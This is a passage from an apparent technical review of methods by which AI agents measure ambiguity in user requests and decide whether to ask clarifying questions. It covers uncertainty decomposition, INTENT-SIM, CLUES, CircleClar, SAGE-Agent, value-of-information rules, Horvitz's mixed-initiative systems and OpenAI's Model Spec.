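Kirchhof and colleagues add that specialists disagree about what epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty mean even when no one can ask clarifying questions. Suppose a learner has concluded that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. Some researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining possibilities differ, which puts it at its maximum. Others measure it by how many possibilities remain, which puts it close to zero. The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to estimate separately. The paper cites Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), who found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two estimates, so a developer who computes both may learn little more than from one alone.

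They still accept the terms as shorthand for the idea behind a method, and consider them useful during training, especially for choosing which examples a model should learn from next. They ask only that researchers state which definition they are using and what the estimate is for.

An agent has more use for knowing what would remove its doubt: the user's answer, a search, or nothing at all. Kirchhof and colleagues write the probability of the next word in a form that separates doubt about the task from other doubts:

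P(y | x) = ∫ P(y | t) P(t | x) dt

Here x is the conversation so far, y is the next word and t is a task the user might have in mind. The integral adds over all possible tasks, and for a short list of readings it is an ordinary sum. Suppose the news and music readings are equally likely, and the agent would always write "music" under the second and never under the first. The probability of "music" is then 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. This total does not show whether the uncertainty is about the task, P(t | x), or about the next word given the task, P(y | t). Telling them apart requires an estimate of each factor, and the formula doesn't provide a way to estimate them.

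### Answering under each clarification

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, estimate the factors by reversing an older technique. In a deep ensemble, developers train several copies of a network from different starting points and give them all the same input. If the copies disagree, the likely cause is missing knowledge, since copies that had all learned the truth would agree. Training several large language models would cost too much, so Hou and colleagues keep one model and vary the input:

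1. A language model writes several clarifications of the input. For "Who is the president of this country?", one might be "This country refers to the US."
2. The model answers each clarified version several times, and a language model groups the answers by meaning.
3. The method averages the answers over all the clarifications and splits the entropy of the result.

The split is:

H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + average of H(Y | X, C)

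For an input X, an answer Y and a clarification C, the total uncertainty about the answer is the entropy H(Y | X), which equals I(Y; C | X) + H(Y | X, C). The first term, the mutual information, measures ambiguity. It is the average number of bits of uncertainty about the answer that learning the clarification removes. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once the input is clear. Li and colleagues split the uncertainty about an agent's next action in the same way, into disagreement between readings of the request and entropy within a reading.

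Two examples, each with one bit of total entropy, show how the method works. In the first, the user has two subscriptions, a news site and a music service, and the agent knows exactly which to cancel under each reading of the request. Averaged over the two clarifications, the agent is equally likely to cancel either one, which gives 1 bit of entropy. After either clarification the entropy is zero, so all the uncertainty comes from the request.

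In the second example, a user asks for the year of a particular battle, and the model answers 1643 half of the time and 1644 the other half. The question has only one reading, so the entropy is 1 bit both before and after clarification. Ambiguity therefore contributes 0 bits to the total, and the model's uncertainty about the answer contributes 1 bit.

Ambiguity and missing knowledge can also occur together. Say a user asks when "the film" came out and could mean either of two films. The model knows the year of one and guesses between two years for the other. Averaged over the two films, its answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. Clarifying which film the user means lowers the entropy to 0.5 bits on average, so the ambiguity accounts for the other 1 bit.

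The total in this formula is the entropy of the answers averaged over clarifications, not of the model's answers to the original request. A model that cancels the music service on every run will still cancel the news site if a clarification says that the user means that one, and the average then has an entropy of 1 bit. The method can therefore detect an ambiguity that repeated sampling misses, as long as one of the clarifications mentions the news site.

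Hou and colleagues call the mutual information aleatoric and describe it as irreducible "no matter how well a model learns", yet they measure it by how much a piece of information would reduce it. These statements are compatible because, as Kirchhof and colleagues explain, asking the user a question can remove ambiguity that more training can't.

### Tests of input clarification

In the main test, GPT-3.5 answered 200 questions from AmbigQA, some ambiguous and some clear. A second dataset, AmbigInst, contains instructions that Hou and colleagues generated with ChatGPT and made ambiguous in obvious ways. For pairs of one ambiguous and one clear input, the table shows how often each method gave the ambiguous one the higher score. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

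| Source of the ambiguity score | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of answers to the original input | 54.9% | 66.0% |
| The model's stated confidence that the input is ambiguous | 55.0% | 57.9% |
| Ensemble made by varying the examples in the prompt | 53.6% | Not tested |
| Mutual information, with clarifications from a language model | 71.7% | 81.3% |
| Mutual information, with clarifications from the dataset | 89.8% | 96.7% |

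Clarifications greatly improved detection, and most remaining errors came from poor ones. Replacing GPT-4's clarifications with AmbigQA's own raised the detection rate on that dataset by 18 points with the same answering model. Hou and colleagues note that the ambiguities in AmbigQA are often subtle, and that some become apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages.

The generated clarifications also caused false alarms. On AmbigQA, the ambiguity score averaged 0.67 for ambiguous questions and 0.28 for clear ones, although a clear question should score near zero. When the generator adds an unnecessary detail to a clear question, it can change the answer and create disagreement that the user's wording did not cause.

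Asking GPT-3.5 whether an input was ambiguous did little better than guessing, but that model is very old, and newer ones may recognise more ambiguity. Tang and colleagues cite Su and Cardie (2026), who found that models can often identify an ambiguous input when asked, yet in ordinary use still answer it without mentioning the ambiguity.

The total uncertainty predicted wrong answers only slightly better than existing scores did. When a wrong answer was paired with a right one, the total uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer in 72.3% of pairs on general-knowledge questions, compared with 70.4% for the best alternative. On school mathematics problems, the figures were 89.7% and 88.3%. The method's main benefit is therefore that it identifies the cause of the uncertainty.

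Hou and colleagues also ran the method again on inputs it had already clarified, and the ambiguity score fell sharply, as it should. In another test, generating more clarifications produced answers that covered more of what the user might have intended. The researchers suggest showing the user the clarifications as a list of options whenever the ambiguity score passes a threshold.

The second term, the uncertainty that remains after clarification, can be attributed to the model's ignorance only if ambiguity is the only source of noise. A free choice, such as which desert animal to name, breaks this assumption. If the generator leaves the question unchanged, variation between valid answers counts as ignorance. If it writes "a desert animal with hooves" and "a desert animal with paws", the variation counts as ambiguity. Both classifications are wrong, because the user would accept either animal.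 Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the second term departs from the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, and they focus on the first term.

### Simulating the user's answers

Zhang and Choi's method, INTENT-SIM, measures the spread of possible readings of a request without answering the request under each one. The model writes a clarifying question, then answers it ten times as the user. A smaller language model groups answers that mean the same thing, and the score is the entropy over the groups.

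For instance, a model that has to translate "There, on the trunk" generates a clarifying question about what type of trunk the user means. In the paper's illustration, 60% of the simulated answers describe the back of a car and 40% a storage chest, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. When the question is how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, 80% of the simulated users mean awards she won and 20% mean nominations, so the entropy is 0.72 bits. These percentages estimate P(i), the probability of each reading, but they come from the model's simulations and not from real users.

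INTENT-SIM needs less compute than input clarification because it skips the answers, but this also means it can't recognise when different readings lead to the same action. For "clear my afternoon", the simulated users may split evenly between noon and one o'clock even when both mean cancelling the same meetings. INTENT-SIM also measures only the ambiguity that its single question addresses. If an agent asks "Cancel now or at the end of the month?", the simulated users' replies won't show whether the request is about news or music.

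Zhang and Choi tested INTENT-SIM with GPT-3 and two Llama 2 models on translation, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They paired inputs where a clarification would improve the output with inputs where it would not. INTENT-SIM gave the input that would benefit from clarification a higher score in 50% to 63% of pairs, depending on the task and model. It beat the three alternatives in four of the six combinations, and its lead was statistically significant in three of those.

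They also limited questions to 10% of inputs. Choosing those inputs at random would achieve about 10% of the improvement from clarifying everything. INTENT-SIM achieved between 6% and 24%, averaging 14% over the six combinations, against 13% for the entropy of ordinary sampled answers. According to the abstract of the paper's 2023 version, the method can "double the performance gains" of random selection at this limit, but the results support that for only one of the six combinations. The abstract of the 2025 version omits the claim.

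These are weak results for a method designed to separate ambiguity from ignorance. The test was demanding, since an input counted only if the model could also use the clarification to produce a better output, and the Llama models translated worse with clarifications than without. But the test was easier than ordinary use in one respect. After INTENT-SIM had selected the inputs, GPT-3.5 wrote the clarifying questions using a list of the correct readings, which an agent would not ordinarily have.

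### Separating ambiguity from instability

Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026), in *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, apply the idea to a problem at the drug company Bayer, where medical researchers use a language model to turn questions about patient records into database queries. The question "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" could refer to patients' ages now or at diagnosis. Either query runs without error and returns a plausible number, so the researcher may never notice that the model used a meaning they didn't intend.

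The CLUES method has the model write several interpretations of the question and then produce three answers under each. A language model rates how similar the interpretations are and how similar the answers are. CLUES uses these ratings to calculate an ambiguity score, which is high when the interpretations differ, and an instability score, which is high when answers under the same interpretation vary.

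The second score, instability, is harder to calculate than in Hou and colleagues' formula. CLUES uses a kind of entropy that allows for partial similarity, and with this kind of entropy, the parts don't add up to the total. Subtracting the ambiguity score from the total gave a negative instability in 37% to 60% of cases, depending on the dataset. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi instead use the Schur complement, an operation from linear algebra, to remove the part of the similarities between answers that the readings account for, and calculate the instability from what is left.

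The first test of CLUES used readings supplied in advance. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered 300 questions from AmbigQA and 300 from a similar dataset whose answers depend on time or place. A question counted as a failure if fewer than 80% of its answers were correct for the readings that produced them. The instability score ranked failures as more uncertain than successes in 63% and 64% of pairs on the two datasets, compared with 55% and 57% for a single entropy calculated over all the answers without separating them by reading.

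The advantage was larger on 109 medical questions, where the instability score reached 76% and the single entropy 60%. Much of that gap depends on a setting that controls how much the calculation smooths out small differences in similarity. With less smoothing, the single entropy rose to 74% while the instability score stayed at about 75%, so the two methods would be nearly equal if the setting were tuned for each.

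In a more realistic test, a language model generated the readings, and only the final answer to the original question counted. The single entropy then did slightly better than the score for variation within each reading, at 69% against 65%, though the difference could be due to chance. The reversal may have occurred because generated readings are worse than supplied ones. The change in scoring could also explain it, because measuring variation within each reading has less of an advantage when only one reading counts.

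Ziletti and D'Ambrosi argue that the two scores are still worth having because they indicate what to do. They divided the questions at the median of each score:

| Ambiguity | Instability | Recommended response | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Answer | 1.5% |
| High | Low | Clarify the question | 3.3% |
| Low | High | Have a person review the query | 3.8% |
| High | High | Clarify and review | 8.9% |

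The last group held about a quarter of the questions and 48 of the 95 errors, so a reviewer who checked only that group would find half the mistakes. The table supports using the scores to find errors, but it does not show that they identify the right remedy, because Ziletti and D'Ambrosi did not test whether clarification would have corrected the errors in the second group or whether review would have corrected those in the third.

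Low instability can also be misleading, because a model that makes the same mistake every time will score low. When the software supplied relevant material to help the models write their queries, instability fell for wrong answers as well as right ones. For GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the median for wrong answers fell from 0.296 to 0.025.

### World ambiguity and model ambiguity

All these methods rely on readings that a model writes, so they measure the ambiguity the model can find, which may be less than the request contains. Tang and colleagues distinguish world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question allows, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers a particular model can give. The question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* has a world ambiguity of two, because Sterling Holloway did in 1967 and Scarlett Johansson did in 2016. Its model ambiguity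 is one for a model that can give only the answer for the later film.

To count answers properly, they first define what a clarification is. They set three conditions:

- Uniqueness: the clarified question has exactly one answer. "Who voiced the snake in the Disney film?" fails because both films are Disney's.
- Faithfulness: that answer is also a correct answer to the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" is perfectly clear but fails because it asks about someone else.
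- Answer equivalence: clarifications with the same answer count as the same clarification, however different their wording.

Under the first two conditions, each clarification leads to exactly one of the original question's answers. The third condition groups clarifications that lead to the same answer. If every correct answer also has at least one clarification, the groups and the correct answers match one to one, so counting distinct answers is the same as counting distinct readings.

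This definition handles "clear my afternoon" correctly, because two readings that cancel the same meetings count as one. But it can also count a question with an unrelated meaning as a clarification. "Who played Black Widow in the Avengers films?" qualifies as a clarification of the question about the snake, because its one answer, Scarlett Johansson, is also a correct answer to that question. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but say it does not happen in practice, because their method generates each clarification from the original question as well as the answer.

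### From answer to clarification and back

Tang and colleagues turn the one-to-one match into a test called CircleClar. The model generates six lists, each meant to contain every plausible answer. For each distinct answer, it writes a clarified question that should lead to that answer, then answers the clarified question ten times without being given the target answer. CircleClar keeps the answer if it is the most common result and appears in at least six of the ten runs.

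Suppose the model lists Sterling Holloway, Scarlett Johansson and Sebastian Cabot, who was in the 1967 film but voiced the panther. The method should keep the first two, because the model should answer "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?" with Holloway and the same question about the 2016 film with Johansson. It should discard Cabot, because no accurate question about the snake has him as its answer. With three candidates, the method makes 6 + 3 + 30 = 39 calls to the model, not counting those that compare answers, which is a lot for an agent that has to repeat the check at every step.

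The researchers tested CircleClar with four models on ambiguous questions and database requests, and compared it with Hou and colleagues' method, which they adapted to return a set of answers. With the small model Qwen3-4B, on 100 carefully checked questions, 64% of the answers CircleClar returned were correct, against 40% for the older method. CircleClar found 80% of the correct answers and the older method found 84%. With GPT-5.5, the two methods were about equally accurate, at 81% and 79%, but CircleClar found only 68% of the correct answers, while the older method found 85%. The check is therefore most useful for small models, which produce more false answers. The comparison somewhat favoured the older method, because the researchers chose its cutoff separately for each model and dataset to get the best result.

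Tang and colleagues then used the number of surviving answers to predict whether a question was ambiguous for the model. CircleClar did best overall, while most of the alternatives, including input clarification and INTENT-SIM, did little better than guessing. Every question in the two test sets was ambiguous, so the task was to pick out those on which the model knew at least two of the answers. A perfect detector of world ambiguity would label every question ambiguous and do no better than guessing, so the low scores are weaker evidence against those methods than they seem.

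The reference labels may also have favored CircleClar. To decide which answers a model knew, the researchers gave it the dataset's clarified questions and checked whether it consistently returned the right answer. CircleClar applies nearly the same check to clarifications the model writes itself.

The checked set of 100 questions exists because AmbigQA contains labeling errors. Its annotators marked "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" as ambiguous by adding different years, although "latest" has only one answer at any given time. They also marked a question about when and where the Winter Olympics began as ambiguous, although it just asks two things. Some of the apparent mistakes in all the AmbigQA tests are therefore labeling errors, and the estimate that 56% of test questions in Natural Questions are ambiguous may be too high.

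### Readings that an agent does not know

An agent can't report an ambiguity if it doesn't know the alternatives. Suppose it has found the music service's receipt but not the news site's. It may generate clarifications about the cancellation date or about pausing the payments, but it won't generate any about the news site. Input clarification, INTENT-SIM and CircleClar would all measure no uncertainty about which service the user means. This would accurately reflect what the agent knows, but the agent might still cancel the wrong subscription.

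Tang and colleagues found that larger models could give more of the correct answers to an ambiguous question, but even the strongest model they tested missed many of them.

One recommendation is that a model decline to answer if it has no valid answer, answer if it has one, and ask for clarification if it has two or more. This is reasonable for a model that works only from memory. Suppose a user asks who voiced Kaa in *The Jungle Book*, and the model has information only about the 2016 film. If it asks "Which film?", the user may reply "the 1967 one", and the model can't answer. But a user who meant the 1967 film is still badly served, because the model answers "Scarlett Johansson" without mentioning that there is another film.

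The rule suits agents less well because they can look things up. Model ambiguity excludes readings that a model can identify but can't answer, a limitation Tang and colleagues acknowledge. An agent may have found receipts from both companies but not the page for cancelling the news subscription. Strictly, it can carry out only one reading, so under the rule it would act. It should instead ask "News or music?", since it can find the cancellation page after the user replies.

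Looking things up can also reveal other readings of the request. An agent that searches the whole mailbox before measuring ambiguity is more likely to find both receipts than one that stops at the first. A list from outside the model, such as the tool parameters that Suri and colleagues count, helps in a similar way. If the agent still misses a reading, it can name the music service before it acts, which gives the user a last chance to supply the alternative.

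## Deciding whether to ask: the value and cost of a question

An agent should ask a question when the answer is likely to improve what it does next by more than the question costs. Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information. To calculate it, an agent needs P(i), the probability of each reading i of the request, and S(a, i), the probability that action a succeeds under reading i.

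### The value of asking

The value of asking is the success rate an agent can expect if it learns the right reading before it acts, minus the best success rate it can get by acting now:

value of asking = Σ P(i) × (best S(a, i) for that reading) − (best Σ P(i) × S(a, i) for any one action)

In the first part, the agent hears the answer and then picks the best action for that reading. In the second, it has to pick one action without knowing which reading is right.

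For "cancel my subscription" from a user with two subscriptions, the value of asking is 0.98 − 0.49 = 0.49. For the gym membership with the unreliable website, it is 0.49 − 0.49 = 0. Both requests have the same overall success probability if the agent doesn't ask, but asking raises it only for the first.

| Request | Success after the answer | Best success now | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
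| "Cancel my subscription", two equally likely | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| "Cancel my subscription", four equally likely | 0.98 | 0.245 | 0.735 |
| "Cancel my subscription", 95% likely to be the music service | 0.98 | 0.931 | 0.049 |
| "Clear my afternoon", both readings cancel the same meetings | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| "Cancel my gym membership", unreliable website | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 |

Spreading the 5% of doubt about the music service over fifty unlikely readings instead of one raises the entropy but leaves the value of asking at 0.049.

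The value of a question can't fall below zero, since the agent could always ignore the answer. The calculated value is an upper limit because it assumes that the user answers correctly and the agent understands the answer. If one answer in ten led the agent to the wrong subscription, the success rate after asking would be 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.88, and the value would fall from 0.49 to 0.39. The question also has to distinguish between the readings of the request, which asking about the cancellation date would not do.

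### Adding the costs

So far a wrong cancellation has counted as no worse than a failed one, and asking has had no cost. To include both, let p be the probability that the agent's reading of the request is correct, and S the chance that its action goes through. Let M be how much worse off the user is after the wrong act than after the right one, and c the cost of the question.

If the agent's guess would have been right, asking gains nothing. If the website times out, the user is no better off for having answered. Asking makes a difference only when the guess is wrong and the action goes through, which happens with probability (1 − p) × S. The agent should therefore ask when:

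(1 − p) × S × M > c

This assumes that the action is equally likely to go through under each reading and that a failed attempt does no harm. If M is 1, the left side for the two subscriptions is 0.5 × 0.98 × 1 = 0.49, the same value of asking as before.

The costs are easiest to compare in minutes of the user's time. In the table, all the figures are invented and every action runs without error.

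| Request | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost of a wrong act | Expected loss from guessing | Cost of the question | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel one of two equally likely subscriptions | 50% | 20 min | 10 min | 0.5 min | Ask |
| The same, but 99% likely to be the music service | 1% | 20 min | 0.2 min | 0.5 min | Act |
| Two equally likely, but one click restores a subscription | 50% | 0.5 min | 0.25 min | 0.5 min | Act |
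| Play a song that exists in two recordings | 50% | 0.2 min | 0.1 min | 0.2 min | Act |
| Delete an old draft, 99% sure which one | 1% | 300 min | 3 min | 0.5 min | Ask |

An agent is right to act on a guess when one reading is much more likely than the others, when the user can easily reverse a mistake, or when a mistake hardly matters. The higher the stakes, the more confident the agent needs to be in its reading. If asking takes half a minute, the agent should be at least 97.5% sure before making a cancellation that would take 20 minutes to fix, and 99.8% sure before deleting a draft that took five hours to write.

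If correcting a mistake takes no longer than answering a question, the agent should guess, even when it is very unsure. But the user can only correct a mistake they notice. In the original story, the user found out the next morning, so an agent that guesses should report which subscription it cancelled.

The time lost to a question also varies. Someone watching the agent work can answer "News or music?" in seconds, while an agent that runs overnight may wait eight hours for a reply. The overnight agent can lose less time by working on the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. Users who are asked too many questions also stop reading them carefully.

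### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research developed a rule of this kind in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that worked with the Outlook email software. When a user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that the user would want to schedule an appointment. It then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

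The choice depends on how good each outcome is for the user. Suppose we rate the outcomes from 0 to 1 as follows:

| LookOut's response | The user wants an appointment | The user does not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0 |

If the probability that the user wants an appointment is p, the expected value of doing nothing is 1 − 0.8p, the value of asking first is 0.8, and the expected value of opening the calendar is p. Doing nothing is best when p is below 0.25, asking is best between 0.25 and 0.8, and opening the calendar is best above 0.8. The program only has to compare its estimate of p with these two thresholds.

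The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. It does less harm on a large screen, where a new window covers less. An unwanted question can also be a nuisance. If the value of an unwanted question falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the range in which LookOut should ask shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.75. Users could set the values or the thresholds themselves.

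A single score is enough for LookOut because its problem is simpler than an agent's. The user may or may not want one particular service, and the calculation assumes that the service works. The score therefore measures only whether the user wants the service, so a low score never means that the task is difficult.

Two other features of LookOut remain useful for agents. The first is the timing of its offers. Horvitz measured how long people read a message before turning to the calendar, found that longer messages took them longer, and had the program wait accordingly. The second is partial action. If a message mentioned a meeting "next week" without a day, LookOut showed the whole week instead of guessing the day. An agent could likewise open the cancellation pages for both subscriptions and leave the last click to the user. Horvitz does not report testing whether the program helped people,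 so the paper supports the logic of the thresholds more than their benefit in practice.

### Asking about the right problem

Paek and Horvitz (2000), in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, applied the same reasoning to spoken conversation, where a system may be unsure of several things at once. Drawing on Herbert Clark's work, they distinguished four levels of uncertainty: whether the person is addressing the system, whether it heard the words correctly, whether it understands what the person wants, and whether the two are engaged in the same activity. Their software, Quartet, estimated the probability of a failure at each level and chose the response with the highest expected value.

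In one of their examples, a visitor tells an automated receptionist about a friend on the third floor and asks whether to call him or have the receptionist fetch him, but the speech recogniser garbles the sentence. The most likely goal, asking for directions, gets a probability of only about one half. The system identifies mishearing as the most likely failure, so it says that it may have misheard and asks the visitor to repeat the request, rather than asking "Do you want directions?" as the probability alone might suggest.

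This is an early form of the argument for keeping sources of doubt separate, since a single score of one half would not have shown whether to ask about the words or the goal. Quartet also checked its confidence against the conversation. When a user kept correcting a slide-show assistant that had high confidence in its speech recognition, the estimated chance of a misunderstanding rose, and the system began to confirm the user's goal before acting. If the corrections continued, it stopped confirming and looked for a fault elsewhere. Paek and Horvitz illustrate these behaviours with sample conversations but give no success rates.

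To choose a question, Quartet calculated the value of each piece of information it could ask for. An exact calculation would consider every possible sequence of questions, so the paper recommends considering only the next one. This shortcut can fail. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a subscription but has four, each equally likely to be the one they mean. The agent can ask only yes-or-no questions, and cancelling the right subscription is worth 1 while cancelling a wrong one is worth −2. After one answer, two subscriptions remain, and guessing between them is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. The agent would still do nothing, so the first question seems worthless. But two questions would identify the subscription, for a gain of 1 minus the cost of asking them.

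In their 2007 paper *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes for Spoken Dialog Systems*, Jason Williams and Steve Young proposed a framework that can plan ahead in this way. A partially observable Markov decision process models a series of decisions in which the decision-maker cannot see the true state and has to infer it from evidence. In a dialogue, the hidden state includes the user's goal. The system keeps a probability for each goal, updates the probabilities after every reply, and chooses what to say based on the expected results over the rest of the conversation. Exact planning requires far more computation as the number of possible goals grows.

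### SAGE-Agent, step by step

Suri and colleagues use the same framework for agents based on language models, with the user's intended tool call as the hidden state. Their system, SAGE-Agent, works as follows:

1. A language model reads the request and proposes candidate tool calls. It gives each parameter a value or marks it as unknown.
2. The system calculates each candidate's certainty, which is the product of 1 for every filled parameter and 1/n for every open one, or 0.0001 if the possible values are unlimited, as with free text. If the best candidate passes a threshold, the agent makes that call.
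3. Otherwise, the language model writes several questions, each aimed at particular parameters.
4. The system scores each question by how much it expects the answer to raise the certainty of the best candidate. It then subtracts a redundancy cost of 0.5 for every time the agent has already asked about the same parameter.
5. If the best question scores less than a tenth of the best candidate's certainty, or the agent has used up its allowance of questions, it makes the best call it has.
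6. If not, it asks the question, removes the values that the answer rules out, and goes back to step 2.

If a call fails, the agent tries to correct it or asks the user about the error.

For example, suppose an agent booking a flight knows everything except the travel class, which can be economy, premium economy, business or first. Its certainty is 0.25. An answer would raise that to 1, so the question is worth 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The agent hasn't asked about the class before, so there is no redundancy cost. The score of 0.75 is far above the stopping point of 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so the agent asks.

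Suppose the user replies "nothing too expensive", and the agent rules out business and first class. Two classes remain, so the certainty is 0.5 and a second question would be worth 0.5. But the agent has already asked about the class once, so the redundancy cost is 0.5 and the score is 0. The agent stops asking and books one of the two.

This measure is called the expected value of perfect information, because it assumes that the answer settles the matter. In SAGE-Agent, it corresponds to the value of asking when every action works and every open value is equally likely. The stopping rule leaves out much of what the rule with costs includes. The first question about any parameter carries no penalty, however busy the user is, and deleting the wrong file counts the same as opening the wrong one. The agent also can't decide to do nothing, so it acts once it has no more questions worth asking.

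A developer could account for the stakes by changing the stopping fraction, which Suri and colleagues recommend setting between 0.1 and 0.3 depending on how critical the task is. Their advice seems backwards, however. They write that a larger fraction leads to more questions, but under their rule the agent stops asking when the score falls below that fraction of the certainty, so a larger fraction makes it stop sooner.

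### Results on ClarifyBench

To test the system, Suri and colleagues built ClarifyBench, a set of simulated tasks in document editing, vehicle control, share trading, travel and file management. Some requests are fully specified, some are ambiguous and some are impossible as written. They made many of the ambiguous requests by removing up to three values from a working tool call and having GPT-4o write versions that left those values out. A person then picked the most natural version. A language model given the missing details simulates the user, answering the agent's questions and making follow-up requests.

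The table shows the results with GPT-4o, now an old model. Coverage is the share of the required tool calls that the agent made with the right parameters. All the agents could ask questions, and the schema-prompted agent's prompt also described the tools' parameters and allowed values.

| Agent | Coverage, ambiguous | Questions, ambiguous | Coverage, fully specified | Questions, fully specified |
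|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 42.88% | 2.68 | 61.17% | 2.15 |
| Schema-prompted agent | 55.70% | 2.56 | 68.11% | 2.10 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.73% | 1.39 | 71.67% | 1.08 |

SAGE-Agent completed more calls correctly and asked about half as many questions. The paper reports 7% to 39% higher coverage on ambiguous tasks, a relative improvement equal to about 4 to 17 percentage points, depending on the comparison.

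Most of the gain over the basic agent may come from the tool descriptions. Adding them to the prompt raised coverage by about 13 points, and SAGE-Agent's scoring added 4 more. The test set has 213 ambiguous requests, and results vary widely between tasks. If the spreads reported with the averages are standard deviations across tasks, the 4-point lead is less than twice its standard error and could be partly due to chance. The drop in the number of questions is about six times its standard error, so it is much less likely to be due to chance.

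In a separate test with 70 tasks of each kind, raising the redundancy cost from 0 to 0.5 cut the number of questions by 18% on ambiguous requests and 27% on fully specified ones, while the accuracy measures changed by less than 3%. Many of the questions the agent would otherwise have asked were therefore unnecessary repeats.

### Does SAGE-Agent separate the two uncertainties?

In the 2026 version of the paper, Suri and colleagues describe their method as "cleanly separating" uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about what the model predicts. The method does leave out the model's confidence in its own words, but there are reasons to doubt that the separation is clean.

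The certainty score is 1 for any value the language model fills in, whether the user supplied it or the model guessed. If the model reads "cancel my subscription", finds the music receipt and puts the music service in its only candidate call, the certainty is 1 and the agent cancels without asking. The estimate of what the user left open therefore still depends on the model's predictions, although it was meant to be independent of them.

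The formula for scoring questions has a similar weakness, because it compares only the candidates that the model has listed. If the model lists one candidate for each travel class, the formula gives a question about the class a value of 0.75. If the model lists a single candidate with the class left blank, the formula as printed gives the question no value, because there are no other candidates to compare.

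Weighting all possible values of a parameter equally is a separate problem. If 94% of the people who make a request like this want economy, an agent that books economy will be right 94% of the time, and the question is worth only 0.06. SAGE-Agent still values it at 0.75, more than twelve times its actual value. It also treats all free-text parameters alike, so a missing subject line lowers certainty as much as a missing recipient. The paper also assumes equal weights between tools and suggests that future versions could learn how people usually use them. Future versions could do the same for parameters, but they would need probabilities from data or from a model's judgment.

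If the score measured only what the user had left open, fully specified requests should produce few questions. With GPT-4o, SAGE-Agent asked 1.08 per task on these requests. Some of those questions may have been reasonable, because each task can include follow-up requests and failed calls, so the comparison with ambiguous requests is more informative. SAGE-Agent asked 1.39 questions per task on ambiguous requests, or 29% more. The increase was 25% for the basic agent and 22% for the schema-prompted agent. SAGE-Agent therefore asked far fewer questions on both kinds of request but was only slightly better at saving them for the requests that needed them. The difference was clearer with Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, where SAGE-Agent asked 52% more questions on ambiguous requests and the schema-prompted agent asked 29% more.

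### Using certainty as a training reward

Suri and colleagues also used the certainty score to train small models on When2Call, a dataset in which a model has to decide whether to call a tool, ask a question, decline or answer directly. The models produced several responses to each prompt, and reinforcement learning made the better-scoring ones more likely.

In ordinary training, choosing the right kind of response earned up to 2 points. For a correct tool call, the new version multiplied those points by the certainty of the call. For a correct question, it multiplied them by 1 minus the certainty of the call the model was considering. A question about a missing free-text value therefore earned almost the full 2 points, and a question asked when no value was missing earned nothing.

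Training with certainty weighting raised accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2% for a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and from 36.7% to 62.9% for one with 7 billion. Ordinary training raised the larger model's accuracy to 45.1%, so the certainty weighting accounts for about 18 points of its 26-point gain. The paper reports the best of three runs for each setting, so the average gain could be smaller.

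The reward has the same flaws as the score. A model gets only half the points for a necessary question about a parameter with two values, such as whether to pause or cancel, because the certainty of the call is already 0.5. It gets nearly all of them for a question about a free-text note, even if the note hardly matters. And when a tool call is the right kind of response, a model that fills in a wrong value loses only a quarter of a point, from another part of the reward. The training clearly taught the models to choose the right kind of response more often on this dataset, but there is less reason to think they learned which missing details matter to users.

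### What developers tell their models

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidance on how its models should behave, treats misunderstanding the user and failing at the task as separate risks with separate remedies (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid misunderstanding the user, a model should consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and ask questions "as appropriate". The other risk is that the model understands the task but makes mistakes, and the remedies include avoiding errors, limiting side effects and expressing uncertainty.

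This division closely resembles the one between uncertainty about the request and confidence in the action. The advice about sensitive actions is also consistent with the principle that a question has no value when every plausible reading of the request leads to the same action.

Under the Spec, agents can handle some gaps without asking. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explained in March 2026 that an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world. In the rule with costs, an agent that keeps its actions small and reversible lowers M, the cost of a wrong act, and so has less need to ask.

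OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models have to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. Faithfulness to human intent is now the first of the Spec's five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part of the Spec explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what people want. This evidence can make one reading of a request so much more likely than the others that the agent no longer needs to ask. It can also mislead an agent into assuming, for example, that a user who cancelled a music service last year must mean the music service again.

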